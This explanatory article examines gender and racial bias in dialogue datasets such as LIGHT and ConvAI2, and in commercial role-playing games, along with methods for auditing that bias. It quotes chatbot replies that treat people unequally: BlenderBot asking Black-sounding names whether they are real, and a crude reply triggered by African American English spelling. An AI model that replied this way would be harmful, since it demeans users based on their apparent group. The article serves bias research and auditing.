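# Gender and other social bias in dialogue datasets, and the methods built to reduce it

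## Dialogue datasets and what counts as bias in them

A dialogue dataset is a collection of conversations that researchers use to train or test conversational systems, such as chatbots and computer game characters. A model trained on these conversations also learns their patterns, including how they portray women and men or people of different races. A well-documented case is LIGHT, a text adventure set in a fantasy world, which Urbanek, Fan and colleagues (2019) introduced with about 11,000 dialogues in *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game*.

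In one of those dialogues, a merchant who looks forward to making more money sets up his booth where a wife is cleaning. She remarks on the thick dust and says the room will take a while, so he might want to come back later. He stays. She doubts that any customers will find their way up there, but says she will get on with her cleaning, and he calls that a good idea. When she asks what he means, he answers that they should both do their jobs, and she tells him not to take that tone with her.

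Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Queens are Powerful too*, print an exchange between a wife and a merchant as an example of gender bias. The wife's lines were written from a short character sketch, which says that her family married her off about five years ago, that she cooks and cleans so that her husband comes home to a meal and a tidy house, and that she loves him dearly because he works so hard. They say that the wife talks only about her cleaning duties and that the merchant is derisive about them. That is a little unfair to the wife, who also questions the merchant's business plan and objects to his manners. Still, a model trained on this text learns which words tend to follow which descriptions, and here the description of a wife is followed by lines about dust.

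### From paid writing to a trained model

A persona is a character sketch, a few sentences long, for a speaker, human or model, to play. Dialogue researchers began using personas because chatbots trained on film subtitles or Twitter posts had learned from thousands of speakers at once, so they had no consistent personality and tended to give empty answers such as "I don't know". *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Persona-Chat dataset to fix this, with 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each. The researchers showed the people writing the personas an example about a vegetarian who likes swimming, whose father used to work for Ford, and who has just started a job in advertising design.

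During training, the model receives the persona and the conversation so far, and predicts the next line. It learns to match what speakers say to the kind of people they are, so a model given an artist's persona will bring up painting. It would learn a link between wives and housework in the same way. After training, a developer can write a new persona and the model will play it.

The writers in both projects were crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. For Persona-Chat, one group of workers invented the personas. The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each a persona and asked them to get to know each other, which produced 10,907 conversations. Zhang and colleagues kept the instructions short on purpose, but early workers talked too much about themselves, so they were told to ask questions as well as answer them. An automatic check returned an error to anyone who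 copied the persona into a message. These rules covered length, copying and turn-taking, and workers were free to make up the character's family, job and gender. LIGHT's crowdworkers had even more to invent, including the places, objects and characters. *Generating Interactive Worlds with Text* (2019) reports that they came from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

Eleven thousand conversations are too few to teach a model a language, so developers train in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge general corpus. The model that Dinan and colleagues used was pre-trained on about 2.2 billion examples from the discussion site Reddit, learning to produce each comment from the thread that led up to it. In fine-tuning, developers continue the same kind of training on a small dataset in the style they want. LIGHT's training portion holds 110,877 utterances of fantasy dialogue, or roughly one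 for every twenty thousand Reddit examples.

Dinan and colleagues counted the words in each dataset that mark a person as male or female, such as *king* and *queen*, using a fixed list, and calculated the male share. It was 73.4% in LIGHT, the highest of six dialogue datasets, and 69.8% in Reddit. If a model pretrained on Reddit talks mostly about men after fine-tuning on LIGHT, it may therefore have already done so before fine-tuning.

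The kind of model also affects how bias in a dataset reaches the reply. A generative model composes its reply word by word, while a ranking model scores existing lines and returns the best match, so it can repeat a crowdworker's stereotyped line verbatim.

### Four things that go by the name of bias

Researchers have used "bias" for at least four properties of a text or a model. These properties often occur together, but a remedy for one can leave another unchanged, so it helps to distinguish them.

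Representation skew means that one group appears, speaks or is mentioned more often than another. It can occur even when no line is clichéd or insulting. Rennick, Clinton and colleagues (2023), in *Gender bias in video game dialogue*, assembled the scripts of 50 commercial role-playing games and found that female characters speak about 35% of the words, mainly because only 29% of the characters are female. The average female character does not speak systematically less than the average male one.

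A stereotype is a fixed association between a group and a role, trait or topic, and the wife with her duster is a plain case. Yet her spoken exchange with the merchant contains no gendered words, such as *he*, *she*, *husband* or *lady*, so counting them would find nothing. The persona behind it describes a woman, but its only gendered words (*husband* twice, *he* twice and *his* once) all refer to a man.

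Skew and stereotype can move in opposite directions, so giving a female character more lines doesn't always reduce bias. Jessie, a character in the 1997 game *Final Fantasy VII*, has 32 lines in the original and 301 in the 2020 remake. Rennick and colleagues classified 22% of her original dialogue as showing technical competence, compared with 10% in the remake. The share that revealed her personality rose from 56% to 82%, and most of that was flirting with the male lead.

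Researchers who rely on their own intuition to decide what counts as a stereotype may be measuring associations that few other people hold. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked 80 people in the United States which of 80 everyday objects Americans associate with women or men. More than half saw a stereotype for 13 of the objects, including handbags and trucks. Nobody saw one for 18 others, including the keyboard, which earlier researchers had presented as an example of a male stereotype.

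A dialogue model can show bias in how it treats its conversation partner. In *Hi, my name is Martha*, Smith and Williams (2021) had two copies of Facebook's BlenderBot chatbot talk to each other, with one opening by giving a name. When the name was Latonya, the other copy called it pretty, asked how to pronounce it and asked whether it was really Latoya. On their own, these replies are small talk, and they become evidence of bias only when compared with replies to other names. Of the first replies containing "pretty name", 57% were to names common among Black Americans and 7% to names common among white Americans. Of those containing "real name", as in asking whether this was the speaker's real name, 96% were to names common among Black Americans.

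Most content filters look for offensive language, but a chatbot can treat people unequally while using very little of it. In BlenderBot's case, an automatic classifier marked only 0.23% of utterances as offensive. LIGHT's personas also include stereotypes that annotators did not flag as offensive. Dinan and colleagues asked three annotators to check every persona for offensive content, and at least one annotator objected to just over 2% of them. None objected to the village woman who spends her days washing clothes and cleaning, or to the farmer's wife who describes herself as loyal, loving and not very attractive.

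A reply that disparages no social group can still be evidence of bias. *Does Gender Matter?* (Liu, Dacon and colleagues, 2019) includes a chatbot's crude reply that praises one song by a musician and compares the rest to excrement. The original prompt had complained about "this music", and the chatbot gave an inoffensive answer. It gave the crude one when the researchers changed the wording to "dis music", a spelling they used to stand for African American English. Readers need both replies to see that the rudeness depends on who seems to be speaking.

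### What researchers have chosen to count

Smith and Williams define bias most broadly, as any measurable difference in the distribution of words or topics between conversations with different groups. In their deliberately harmless example, a chatbot is biased if it talks about sandwiches more often with people who have women's names. An advantage of this definition is that nobody has to decide in advance which topics are suspect. In roughly a million generated conversations, the words that BlenderBot most overused with women's names included *waitress*, *mall*, *fashion* and *broccoli*, while those it most overused with men's names included *finance*, *poker* and *engineering*. The definition treats *broccoli* and *waitress* the same way, so explaining why only *waitress* is a concern requires a separate criterion.

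Smith and Williams also acknowledge in a footnote that some people may want a chatbot to respond to who they are, and could feel that a perfectly uniform one erases their identity. They aim for a chatbot that assumes nothing from a name, but grant that other settings might be legitimate once people can control these systems better.

Liu and colleagues define fairness more narrowly. They compare a chatbot's replies to two versions of a prompt, called a parallel context pair, in which the words that mark a group are swapped for their counterparts. In one pair, the chatbot is told that *he* has a cute laugh and smile, and it agrees that he is the sweetest. When the prompt uses *she* instead, the chatbot replies that she is cute but also "kinda evil". A single pair proves little, so they call a model fair when its replies have the same average score for both versions across a great many pairs.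 Researchers can choose what to score, such as politeness, positive or negative sentiment, variety of wording, or the number of words about careers and family.

Under this definition, fairness depends on the score used, so a model can be fair in its politeness and unfair in how often it brings up weddings. The definition also measures only differences between replies, so a model that insults women and men equally often counts as fair in politeness. A model that tells everyone three stories about kings for each one about a queen might also count as fair on any of these scores. The definition suits the question of how a chatbot treats different people, but it does not capture skew in what the chatbot talks about.

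Neither definition explains what is wrong with the difference it picks out. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) make this complaint about research on bias in language technology in *Language (Technology) is Power*, a review of 146 papers. They found that 16% gave only a vague motivation or none, and that 32% had no apparent ethical reasoning behind them and often focused on the system's accuracy instead. One of their examples comes from Liu and colleagues, who wrote that discriminatory behaviour would spoil the user experience, without specifying whose experience or how. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and to work with the communities that the technology affects.

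Blodgett and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes something unfairly, such as credit or jobs. A representational harm occurs when a system shows a group in a worse light than others, demeans it or fails to acknowledge that it exists. Of the 146 papers they surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The fantasy game's dialogue between the merchant and the wife does not allocate anything, so any harm it does is representational. It presents housework as the purpose of wives, to players who may be women themselves. Blodgett and colleagues would consider that reason enough for concern, even if the bias never reached a system that allocates jobs, such as recruiting software.

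The survey by Blodgett and colleagues is often cited, but its advice has changed practice less than one might expect. Smith and Williams cite it and define bias explicitly, which most others do not. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from ten years of leading conferences and found that 155 offered no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical or technical one. Of those 155, 94 appeared after the survey. The field's attention is also uneven, with 151 of the reviewed papers dealing with gender and 57 with race or ethnicity.

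### How much it matters in use

The evidence is too weak to claim that biased dialogue makes its audience more sexist. Bègue, Sarda and colleagues (2017) surveyed 13,520 French people aged 11 to 19 for *Video Games Exposure and Sexism in a Representative Sample of Adolescents* and found that those who spent more time on video games held somewhat more sexist attitudes, after allowing for gender and social background. The survey cannot show whether the games shaped these attitudes or people who already held them were drawn to games. Noël, Larøi and Burnay (2021), in *The Impact of Sexualized Video Game Content and Cognitive Load*, still described the effect of sexualised games on attitudes toward women as largely unclear.

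The most careful experiment concerns image search, so it applies to dialogue only by analogy. Wang and colleagues showed 600 people a page of search results with planted errors. Some saw photographs of women wrongly labelled as containing an oven. Others saw the same error on photographs of men, or saw photographs of women wrongly labelled as containing a bowl. The stereotyped errors produced no statistically significant change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. The participants saw the errors only once and briefly, and the researchers suspect that any effects build up over years.

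In a separate study of 100 people, women rated the stereotyped mistakes about one point more harmful than neutral ones on a scale from 0 to 9, while men showed no clear difference. In a larger follow-up, though, men reported more distress when the system put a skirt on a man than on a woman. Wang and colleagues think some of this discomfort may reflect intolerance, which designers should give less weight. Designers therefore cannot simply minimise the total number of complaints.

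The best measurements of bias in deployed chatbots come from OpenAI. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated replies as if the user had a typically female or a typically male name. A language model then judged whether the two replies together reinforced a harmful stereotype. Across random English prompts, fewer than one pair in a thousand did. They found no significant difference in the quality of the answers. The low rate of stereotyping is partly due to reinforcement learning that steers the model toward replies people prefer, a training stage that the LIGHT models lacked. Across four models and tasks, the bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after this stage than before it.

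A rate below 0.1% still amounts to many cases when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, and none of them can see how it would have answered the same question from someone with a different name. Eloundou and colleagues say they cannot determine the real-world effects of these differences. OpenAI still uses the test, and its 2026 safety documentation for GPT-5.6 includes a first-person fairness evaluation. The 2024 study's creative-writing results are more relevant to anyone building game characters. Rates were highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where the prompt least constrains who people are and what they do. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model tested, the average rate for story writing was above 2%.

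## How bias enters a crowdsourced fantasy corpus

The crowdworkers who built LIGHT had to decide many hundreds of times who a character would be. Urbanek and colleagues split the work into small tasks, most of which started from text that workers had written in an earlier task. An assumption made early, such as that a king sits on the throne, could therefore reach the finished dialogues without anyone making it again.

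### From a castle to a conversation

Urbanek and colleagues began by choosing 37 categories of location, including castles, palaces, temples, farms, ports and taverns. The categories have no gender, but they suggest jobs. A castle, for example, needs a ruler, guards and servants. The researchers chose a fantasy world because they expected workers to share an idea of what belongs in one, which would keep thousands of separate contributions consistent. That was sensible, but a shared idea of fantasy probably also includes assumptions about which jobs men and women hold.

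A worker received one category and invented a place within it, with a physical description, a history and two neighbouring places. This task produced 663 locations. The example in the instructions was a throne room with paintings of past kings, where the present king likes to impress ambassadors. Workers could have invented a queen, but anyone who stayed close to the example wrote a man into the location before the list of characters existed.

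In the next task, workers read the description, copied out the characters in it and added at least two others who might be there. The example answer for the throne room listed the king and the ambassadors. An automatic check required the copied entries to share words with the description, so a king in the description had to be listed as a king. Workers had a real choice only in the characters they added, such as a queen or another guard.

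In another task, workers turned these entries into characters. They reduced each one to a singular noun, so that "Sneaky Thieves who stole the gold" became a sneaky thief, and wrote three to five sentences in the character's voice. Titles such as *king* and *wife* fix the gender, so the worker decided only what the person does all day, and these choices introduced the cooking and cleaning. For a thief or a gravedigger, the worker could choose a gender or leave it open. The finished collection has 1,755 characters, including animals and trolls.

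Workers then described each character as a stranger would see it, and listed what it carried, wore and wielded. The researchers' instructions for this step added some gender cues. The sample persona, a knight who misses home and fears sharp objects, did not specify the knight's gender, but the sample description used "he". A note about leaving the weapons box empty gave a maid as an example of someone unlikely to wield anything.

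To collect the dialogues, the researchers paired workers and gave each pair two characters in one location. Some characters already belonged there, and the researchers drew others at random. Each worker saw a persona and a description of the place and its objects, and the two took turns speaking and acting. They produced 10,777 dialogues, or 21,554 speaking parts for 1,755 characters. Each persona, along with any stereotype in it, therefore shaped about twelve conversations on average.

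Some characters acquired a gender only at this last stage, in the conversation itself. One dialogue printed by Urbanek and colleagues features a "cleaning person" whose persona describes forty years of scrubbing palace floors but gives no gender. The worker playing the part introduced the character as Gretchen. In another dialogue, a president's persona mentions an election victory and great power but no gender, and the mayor answers "Yes, sir". Two examples don't show how often this happens, but an audit of the personas alone will miss such cases.

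Quality control does not seem to have reduced any of this bias, and may have increased it. The researchers threw out nearly half of the work from the first pilots, tested workers before letting them write dialogue, let partners report each other, and read at least two dialogues from each worker. They were looking for problems such as profanity, modern objects, slow replies and workers who ignored their personas. Dinan and colleagues suggest that a stereotyped persona may prime a worker to write stereotyped dialogue, which would account for the wife who talks about dust. A simpler explanation is that the worker was following instructions, since the researchers could block someone who was given a persona about cleaning and ignored it.

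### Counting the characters

Dinan and colleagues measured the result by asking annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label each character as male, female or neutral from its name and persona. Annotators chose neutral when the gender was not explicit. The researchers also counted the gendered words in the personas. They did the same for ConvAI2, a version of Persona-Chat whose personas describe ordinary modern people.

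| | Female characters | Male characters | Neutral characters | References to women | References to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIGHT | 159 | 258 | 1,460 | 439 | 1,238 |
| ConvAI2 | 1,109 | 1,048 | 4,214 | 1,283 | 1,148 |

LIGHT has about 1.6 male characters for every female one, while ConvAI2 has slightly more women than men. The gap is wider in LIGHT's personas, which mention men 2.8 times as often as they mention women. Dinan and colleagues take this as a sign that many characters are defined by their relationships to men. Their examples include the king's chief wife, whose persona describes her father's kingdom, her sons' prospects and what will happen when her husband dies.

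That is a fair description of the chief wife, but the total number of references to men cannot show that she is typical. The total also includes kings who call themselves kings and servants of either gender who mention a king. Separate counts for each gender would be more informative, because they would show whether women's personas mention men more often than men's personas mention women.

The personas of men also follow stereotypes. Dinan and colleagues' examples include a father who provides meat and a roof, and a husband who tries to be strong. LIGHT's "daughter" spends most of her time on household chores, while its "son" is rich and spoiled and enjoys running around the castle.

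In both LIGHT and ConvAI2, the gender balance of the personas closely matches that of the dialogues. Male words make up 74% of the gendered words in LIGHT's personas and 73% in its dialogues. For ConvAI2, the figures are 47% and 50%. This is what we would expect if workers carried the skew over from the personas they were given. But these are only two datasets, and LIGHT's fantasy setting, with its many kings, could have raised both of its figures independently.

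The character counts depend on the annotators, who may have read a gender into roles that have none. Dinan and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, with "doctor" as their example, and say that it may have widened the gap. Other research makes this plausible. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) analysed a corpus of more than 630 billion English words and found that writers use *person* and *people* more like words for men than like words for women. *Multi-region investigation of 'man' as default in attitudes* reviews earlier research which found that people asked to imagine a person also tend to think of a man.

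Still, misreading probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the female labels are right, annotators would need to have misread 99 of the 258 characters they labeled male for the true numbers to be equal. The exact size of the gap is uncertain.

### Fifty commercial games as a comparison

Professional writers also create too few women. Rennick and colleagues studied 50 role-playing games from 1986 to 2020, with 13,587 characters in total. Women speak 35.16% of the words, which the researchers attributed to a shortage of women (29.37% of the gendered characters) rather than to smaller parts for each woman. They tested this with two permutation baselines, which shuffle the data many times to simulate what it would look like without a particular bias. They avoided standard significance tests because a few characters speak most of the words and one character's lines are not independent of each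 other.

To test for a shortage of women, researchers kept each character's lines and had a computer assign every character a gender at random, with equal odds, 100,000 times. The female share of the words in these simulated scripts centres on one half. The real share is 9.52 standard deviations below that, too large a gap to be plausibly explained by chance.

To test whether women get smaller parts, the researchers kept each character's gender fixed and shuffled the parts, so one character could get all of another's lines. This kept the number of women the same but removed any tendency to give them less to say. If writers had given women smaller parts, their actual share of the dialogue would be lower than in the simulations. It was 1.24 standard deviations higher, which is within the range expected by chance.

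A small example shows why both tests are necessary. Suppose a game has 30 women and 70 men who each speak the same number of words, so women have 30% of the dialogue. Assigning genders at random would reveal a shortage, because women would average 50% in the simulated scripts, but shuffling the parts would not detect it, because every part is the same size. The commercial games as a whole resemble this example, but in ten of them female characters also had significantly smaller parts than male ones.

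LIGHT shows the same pattern for a more mechanical reason. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) lists about 13,000 of its lines by male characters, 8,000 by female characters and 83,000 by characters of unknown gender. Women speak about 38% of the lines with a known gender, the same as their share of the gendered characters. Because the two players take turns, neither can have many fewer lines than the other in a conversation. Female characters can have fewer lines overall only if there are fewer of them or if they appear in fewer dialogues.

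Of LIGHT's 417 gendered characters, 159 (38%) are female, compared with 29% in the commercial games. The two figures are not strictly comparable because gender was coded differently. Rennick and colleagues coded it as a typical player would perceive it, using titles, appearance, pronouns, voice actors and fan wikis, and classed only about 8% of characters as neutral. LIGHT's annotators had only a name and a few sentences to judge from, and labelled 78% as neutral.

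The 417 are therefore the characters whose text suggested a gender, and women may be overrepresented among them. A writer who thinks of guards as men has no reason to mention that a guard is male, but will probably mention that one is female. The writers of LIGHT's neutral guards and thieves may have imagined many of them as men, which would put the real share of women below 38%. Any annotators who read neutral roles as male would instead have lowered the 38% figure. Without knowing the size of either effect, we cannot tell whether the crowdworkers did better than the professionals.

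Women in a script may talk to each other less than expected even when there are enough of them. For 38 of the games, Rennick and colleagues compared the order of speakers with that in scripts whose lines were randomly ordered. A man's line follows another man's 66% of the time, 10 percentage points more than in the random scripts. A woman's line follows another woman's 32% of the time, 11 points less than in the random scripts. *Final Fantasy X-2*, which has three female leads, does not have this shortage. The next speaker is only a rough guide to whom a line addresses, but it is good enough for a comparison across millions of words.

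LIGHT has fewer female characters than male ones, and even unbiased pairing would make conversations between two women much rarer than conversations between two men. If characters were paired at random, about 15% of the dialogues between two gendered characters would be between two women and 38% between two men.

Rennick and colleagues advise game developers to start with the simplest remedy, adding female characters, and then to give women a wider range of roles and balance who talks to whom. They also recommend monitoring the whole cast while the game is still being written, because the skew in dialogue is slightly worse among minor characters. Finally, they suggest writing a character as one gender and changing it before release, to get around assumptions that writers don't notice they are making.

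They are more cautious about letting an algorithm assign gender. In *The Elder Scrolls II: Daggerfall*, the program makes ordinary citizens male or female with equal probability, but it assigns jobs first and makes every guard a man, so the game has slightly more men than women overall. Most of LIGHT's workers also received a role before they had a chance to think about gender.

### Workers, genre or task design

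LIGHT's shortage of women could be due to the workers, the fantasy genre or the design of the tasks, and a developer would respond differently to each. Recruiting other writers or moving to another setting is a major change, but replacing a king with a queen in the instructions is quick.

A general habit of writing about men is not enough to explain why LIGHT has so few women, because crowdworkers also wrote the ConvAI2 personas, where women slightly outnumber men. Crowdworkers may still have brought traditional ideas about what women and men do. *Experimental Narratives* (Beguš, 2023) compared stories that crowdworkers and language models wrote from the same prompts about creating and falling in love with an artificial human. The workers' stories were less progressive about gender roles and sexuality than those by GPT-3.5 and especially GPT-4. The prompts had nothing to do with medieval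 fantasy, so that genre cannot be responsible for the difference. But the comparison concerns roles, so it does not explain the small number of women in LIGHT.

Hiring more women to write would not necessarily reduce the bias. *Shirtless and Dangerous* (Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein, 2016) analysed 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction from the website Wattpad. Men used 1.23 male pronouns for every female one, and women used 1.25. The women also wrote the same stereotypes as the men.

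The Wattpad stories also suggest that genre alone does not explain LIGHT's gender imbalance. Dinan and colleagues think the medieval setting probably encouraged workers to reproduce the inequalities of the period, although they note that fantasy writers don't have to do so. On Wattpad, fantasy had 0.97 male pronouns for every female one, the lowest ratio of the twenty genres, compared with 1.08 in historical fiction and 1.31 in science fiction. Amateur writers can evidently include many women in fantasy when they choose the story themselves. Those women may still be stereotyped, since Fast and colleagues found dominant men and submissive women in nearly every genre.

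Women's share of the dialogue in commercial games does not follow genre neatly either. According to the ranking in the University of Glasgow's *Largest study of video games reveals men say twice as much as women* (2023), women speak 32% and 40% of the dialogue in two of the studio BioWare's *Dragon Age* fantasy games, and between 40% and 44% in its science fiction trilogy, *Mass Effect*. But they speak only 29% in BioWare's *Star Wars* game, which is also set in space.

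The best experimental evidence supports task design as a source of bias, although it does not concern gender. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 crowdsourced datasets, most of which test reading comprehension. They identified the most common phrase pattern in the examples shown to each dataset's workers and found it, on average, in about 61% of the items those workers wrote. For one dataset, 36% of the examples asked for somebody's name with the same opening words, and so did about 59% of the workers' questions. When the researchers collected new questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples, the patterns became much rarer.

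If workers copy the opening words of a question from their instructions, they may well copy the characters too. LIGHT's instructions included kings in the throne room, a knight called "he" and an unarmed maid. Better examples are not a complete remedy, since workers later wrote three male characters for each female one even after the researchers had shown them a female adventurer. They were still writing for the same fantasy world, so the imbalance could reflect their own habits or the genre's.

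The comparison with ConvAI2 cannot show whether the fantasy genre causes LIGHT's bias, because the datasets also differ in the writing task. ConvAI2's writers invented a person from nothing, whereas LIGHT's were given a role such as *guard* and supplied the rest. The most plausible explanation, though still a conjecture, is that genre and task both contribute, because workers fall back on familiar fantasy figures when given a role and a conventional example. This would account for the gender balance in ConvAI2 and in Wattpad's fantasy stories, where writers choose their own characters.

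To test whether the genre or the instructions affect the share of female characters, researchers could randomly assign workers to write characters for a medieval castle or a modern hospital. Within each setting, some workers would start from a role and others from a blank page, and the example in the instructions would feature a man, a woman or nobody. If the share of women were higher in the hospital under the same instructions, the genre would be at least partly responsible. If the share rose when the example changed, the instructions would be at least partly responsible. The researchers should also record each worker's gender, which the papers on LIGHT do not report, and ask each writer whether the character is a man or a woman, so that a second group of people doesn't have to guess.

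An easier test could use the existing data. Workers listed the characters mentioned in a location description separately from those they added themselves. If the added characters are male as often as the mentioned ones, the workers were not just passing on the skew in the descriptions. If the added characters are more balanced, much of the skew came from the descriptions, and a developer could start by correcting those.

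## Auditing a dialogue dataset for bias

An auditor examines a dialogue dataset before anyone trains a model on it. Audits tend to start with counting words, which is quick even for millions of lines. The auditor can then look for patterns that no word list contains by asking people to read some of the text or by training a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), though all three methods miss some bias.

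### Counting gendered words

An auditor can use a list of gendered words to calculate two figures. The share of gendered words is the fraction of all words in the text that are on the list. The male share is the fraction of those gendered words that are male, so it is 50% when male and female words are equally common.

Suppose a guard says "The king wants his supper" and a cook answers "Tell him the queen ate it". Four of the eleven words (*king*, *his*, *him* and *queen*), or 36%, are gendered. Three of those four, or 75%, are male. The speakers mention one man and one woman, but they use pronouns only for the king, so he counts three times. The guard and the cook do not count, because nothing in the text shows their gender.

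Dinan and colleagues calculated both figures for six datasets and called the male share "% male bias". Of the three datasets not yet introduced, Wizard of Wikipedia has conversations about encyclopedia topics, Daily Dialog has everyday conversations, and Empathetic Dialogues has conversations about emotional experiences. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two and show how often male and female words occur.

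| Dataset | Gendered words | Male share | Male words per 10,000 | Female words per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIGHT | 0.94% | 73.4% | 69 | 25 |
| Reddit | 1.32% | 69.76% | 92 | 40 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.076% | 65.9% | 5 | 3 |
| Daily Dialog | 1.02% | 59.04% | 60 | 42 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.07% | 53.45% | 111 | 96 |
| ConvAI2 | 1.28% | 50.05% | 64 | 64 |

LIGHT's high male share is due to a shortage of female words, with 25 per 10,000 compared with 64 in ConvAI2. Its male words are about as frequent as in ConvAI2 and much rarer than in Empathetic Dialogues. Deleting male words would bring LIGHT's male share closer to 50% but would not add any references to women.

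The figure for Wizard of Wikipedia warrants more caution because fewer than one word in a thousand is gendered, and a modest change in topics could shift the male share considerably.

A dataset with a male share of 50% can still contain stereotypes. The share is 50% for "the king rules and the queen sews", and it stays 50% if the two swap jobs. ConvAI2's near-perfect balance is therefore not evidence of what its men and women do.

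A much larger and more recent dataset has the same problem. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) audited the 2.1 million instruction-response pairs used to fine-tune OLMo 3, an open language model. Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones, so about 48% of the gendered words were male. The researchers then chose 15 occupations, found the examples that mention each one, and had a classifier label the person's gender. In most of the occupations, the people were predominantly male, even though the total word count leaned slightly toward women.

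Neither figure predicted how the model would behave, so auditing the data can't replace testing the model. After the model was fine-tuned on this data, its odds of making a worker of unspecified gender a woman were 2.3 times as high as before. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the small surplus of female words cannot explain such a large change, and the male-dominated occupations would suggest a change in the other direction.

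A count also depends on the word list. The lists that Dinan and colleagues used omit *hag* and *wench*, which are common in LIGHT. Adding these words would lower the male share of gendered words, so insults to women would make LIGHT look more balanced.

Later researchers have used much longer lists. The one in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) has 7,307 male words and 6,948 female ones. But a longer list doesn't help with words whose gender depends on the words around them, such as *bag*, which can be an insult to a woman, but only after *old*.

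### Asking people to find sexism

Human readers can notice a stereotype that no list contains, but what they flag depends partly on what the auditor asks them. In the review that flagged just over 2% of LIGHT's personas, annotators could mark each persona as "offensive" or "maybe offensive", and had to give a category (racist, sexist, classist or other) and a reason for each mark. Dinan and colleagues let the annotators use their own definitions. One annotator's "maybe" was enough to flag a persona. The researchers removed the flagged personas and their dialogues from the dataset.

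The annotators passed the village housewives and also a "shady lady", whom Dinan and colleagues include in the 2019 version of their paper. She sells sex in a tavern, shares the money with the tavern keeper and is falling ill with syphilis. The researchers thought it sexist that a girl says in her persona that she regularly cleans and cooks dinner, but they acknowledged that other people might not notice.

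The 2% figure is therefore poor evidence that LIGHT has few stereotypes. The annotators were looking for offensive content, and they considered whether it was sexist only after finding it offensive. A farmer's wife who likes animals and helps on the farm is not offensive, and plenty of real people fit that description. The stereotype becomes visible when one wife after another cooks and cleans while few women do anything else, so someone who judges personas one at a time is unlikely to notice it.

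Asking about bias indirectly may work better. When Dinan and colleagues later asked people to compare conversations with two chatbots, they found that asking for the speaker's gender was more effective than asking about sexism. An auditor could similarly remove names and titles from a dataset and ask annotators to guess whether a man or a woman is speaking. If they are right much more often than chance, the dataset's men and women talk differently. The annotators wouldn't have to agree on what sexism is, although somebody would still have to decide whether the difference is objectionable.

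Annotators can also compare texts with each other. In *Fifty Shades of Bias*, Hada, Seth and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write 1,000 statements with varying degrees of gender bias. In one, a man enters an office confidently while a woman hesitates at the door. Twenty annotators picked the most and least negatively biased statements in sets of four. These two choices determine five of the six pairwise comparisons in a set, all but the one between the middle two statements. A statement's score is the proportion of times annotators picked it as most biased minus the proportion of times they picked it as least biased.

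The rankings were quite reliable. When the researchers repeatedly split the judgements into random halves and ranked the statements from each half, the two rankings correlated at 0.86 on average. This method would place the farmer's wife, who was cleared in the yes-or-no review, on a scale.

The annotators all came from Microsoft Research India, so people elsewhere might rank the statements differently. A ranking also doesn't show at what point bias becomes unacceptable. Hada and colleagues had planned to include conversations, but dropped them because too many of the ones GPT-3.5 wrote were neutral. They suspect that bias takes more text to become apparent in a conversation than in a single statement. If so, annotators should read whole dialogues, which takes much longer.

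### Detecting gender with a classifier

A classifier can cover far more text than people can read. *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017) ran automatic detectors over dialogue datasets and found offensive language in 3.63% of a Twitter dataset and hate speech in 0.63%. Such detectors detect insults, so they would probably not flag LIGHT's housewives, just as the annotators did not.

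The classifier in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* detects gender instead. Dinan and colleagues trained it to predict separately the gender of the person a line is about, the person it addresses and the person speaking. If a woman tells her brother that their grandfather is ill, the correct answers are male, male and female, whereas a count of gendered words would register only *grandfather*.

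The classifier's training data came from eight datasets that gave some indication of gender. Wikipedia supplied about 10 million examples about men and 1 million about women, so the researchers showed the classifier examples from the smaller groups more often. Yelp reviews supplied a million examples by men and a million by women. Film subtitles, ConvAI2 and LIGHT supplied lines with both a speaker and an addressee. Where the speaker's gender was unknown, as in most of LIGHT, the researchers assigned one at random and kept switching it during training. This taught the classifier to treat both genders as about equally likely in such lines.

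For the main test, crowdworkers rewrote lines to make the gender very clear. A mention of "her dog" was clear enough, but "I went for a coffee with my friend" was not. The table compares accuracy on the rewritten lines and on ordinary lines from two of the dialogue datasets. Each figure outside the first two columns averages the accuracy for men and for women, so a classifier that always answered "male" would score 50%.

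| Whose gender | Rewritten lines, men | Rewritten lines, women | Rewritten lines, average | LIGHT | ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person spoken about | 64% | 61% | 63% | – | – |
| Person spoken to | 73% | 83% | 78% | 60% | 54% |
| Speaker | 67% | 78% | 72% | 59% | 55% |

A specialised version, trained only to judge whom a line is about, reached 70% on that task. The scores on LIGHT and ConvAI2 are probably low both because the classifier is weak and because the lines contain little evidence of gender. For example, nobody could tell from "Yes it should be ok", one of the merchant's lines, whether a man or a woman is speaking. The classifier is not accurate enough to fill in the missing genders of LIGHT's speakers, because about four in ten labels would be wrong.

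The classifier is more useful for showing how much a word count misses. Dinan and colleagues trained a version only on Wikipedia, and it classified text as male, female or neutral with an average accuracy of 82%. Accuracy fell only to 79% when they removed all the words on a gendered list, and to 73% when they also removed names, compared with 33% for random guessing. Much of the evidence of gender must therefore be in words that such lists leave out.

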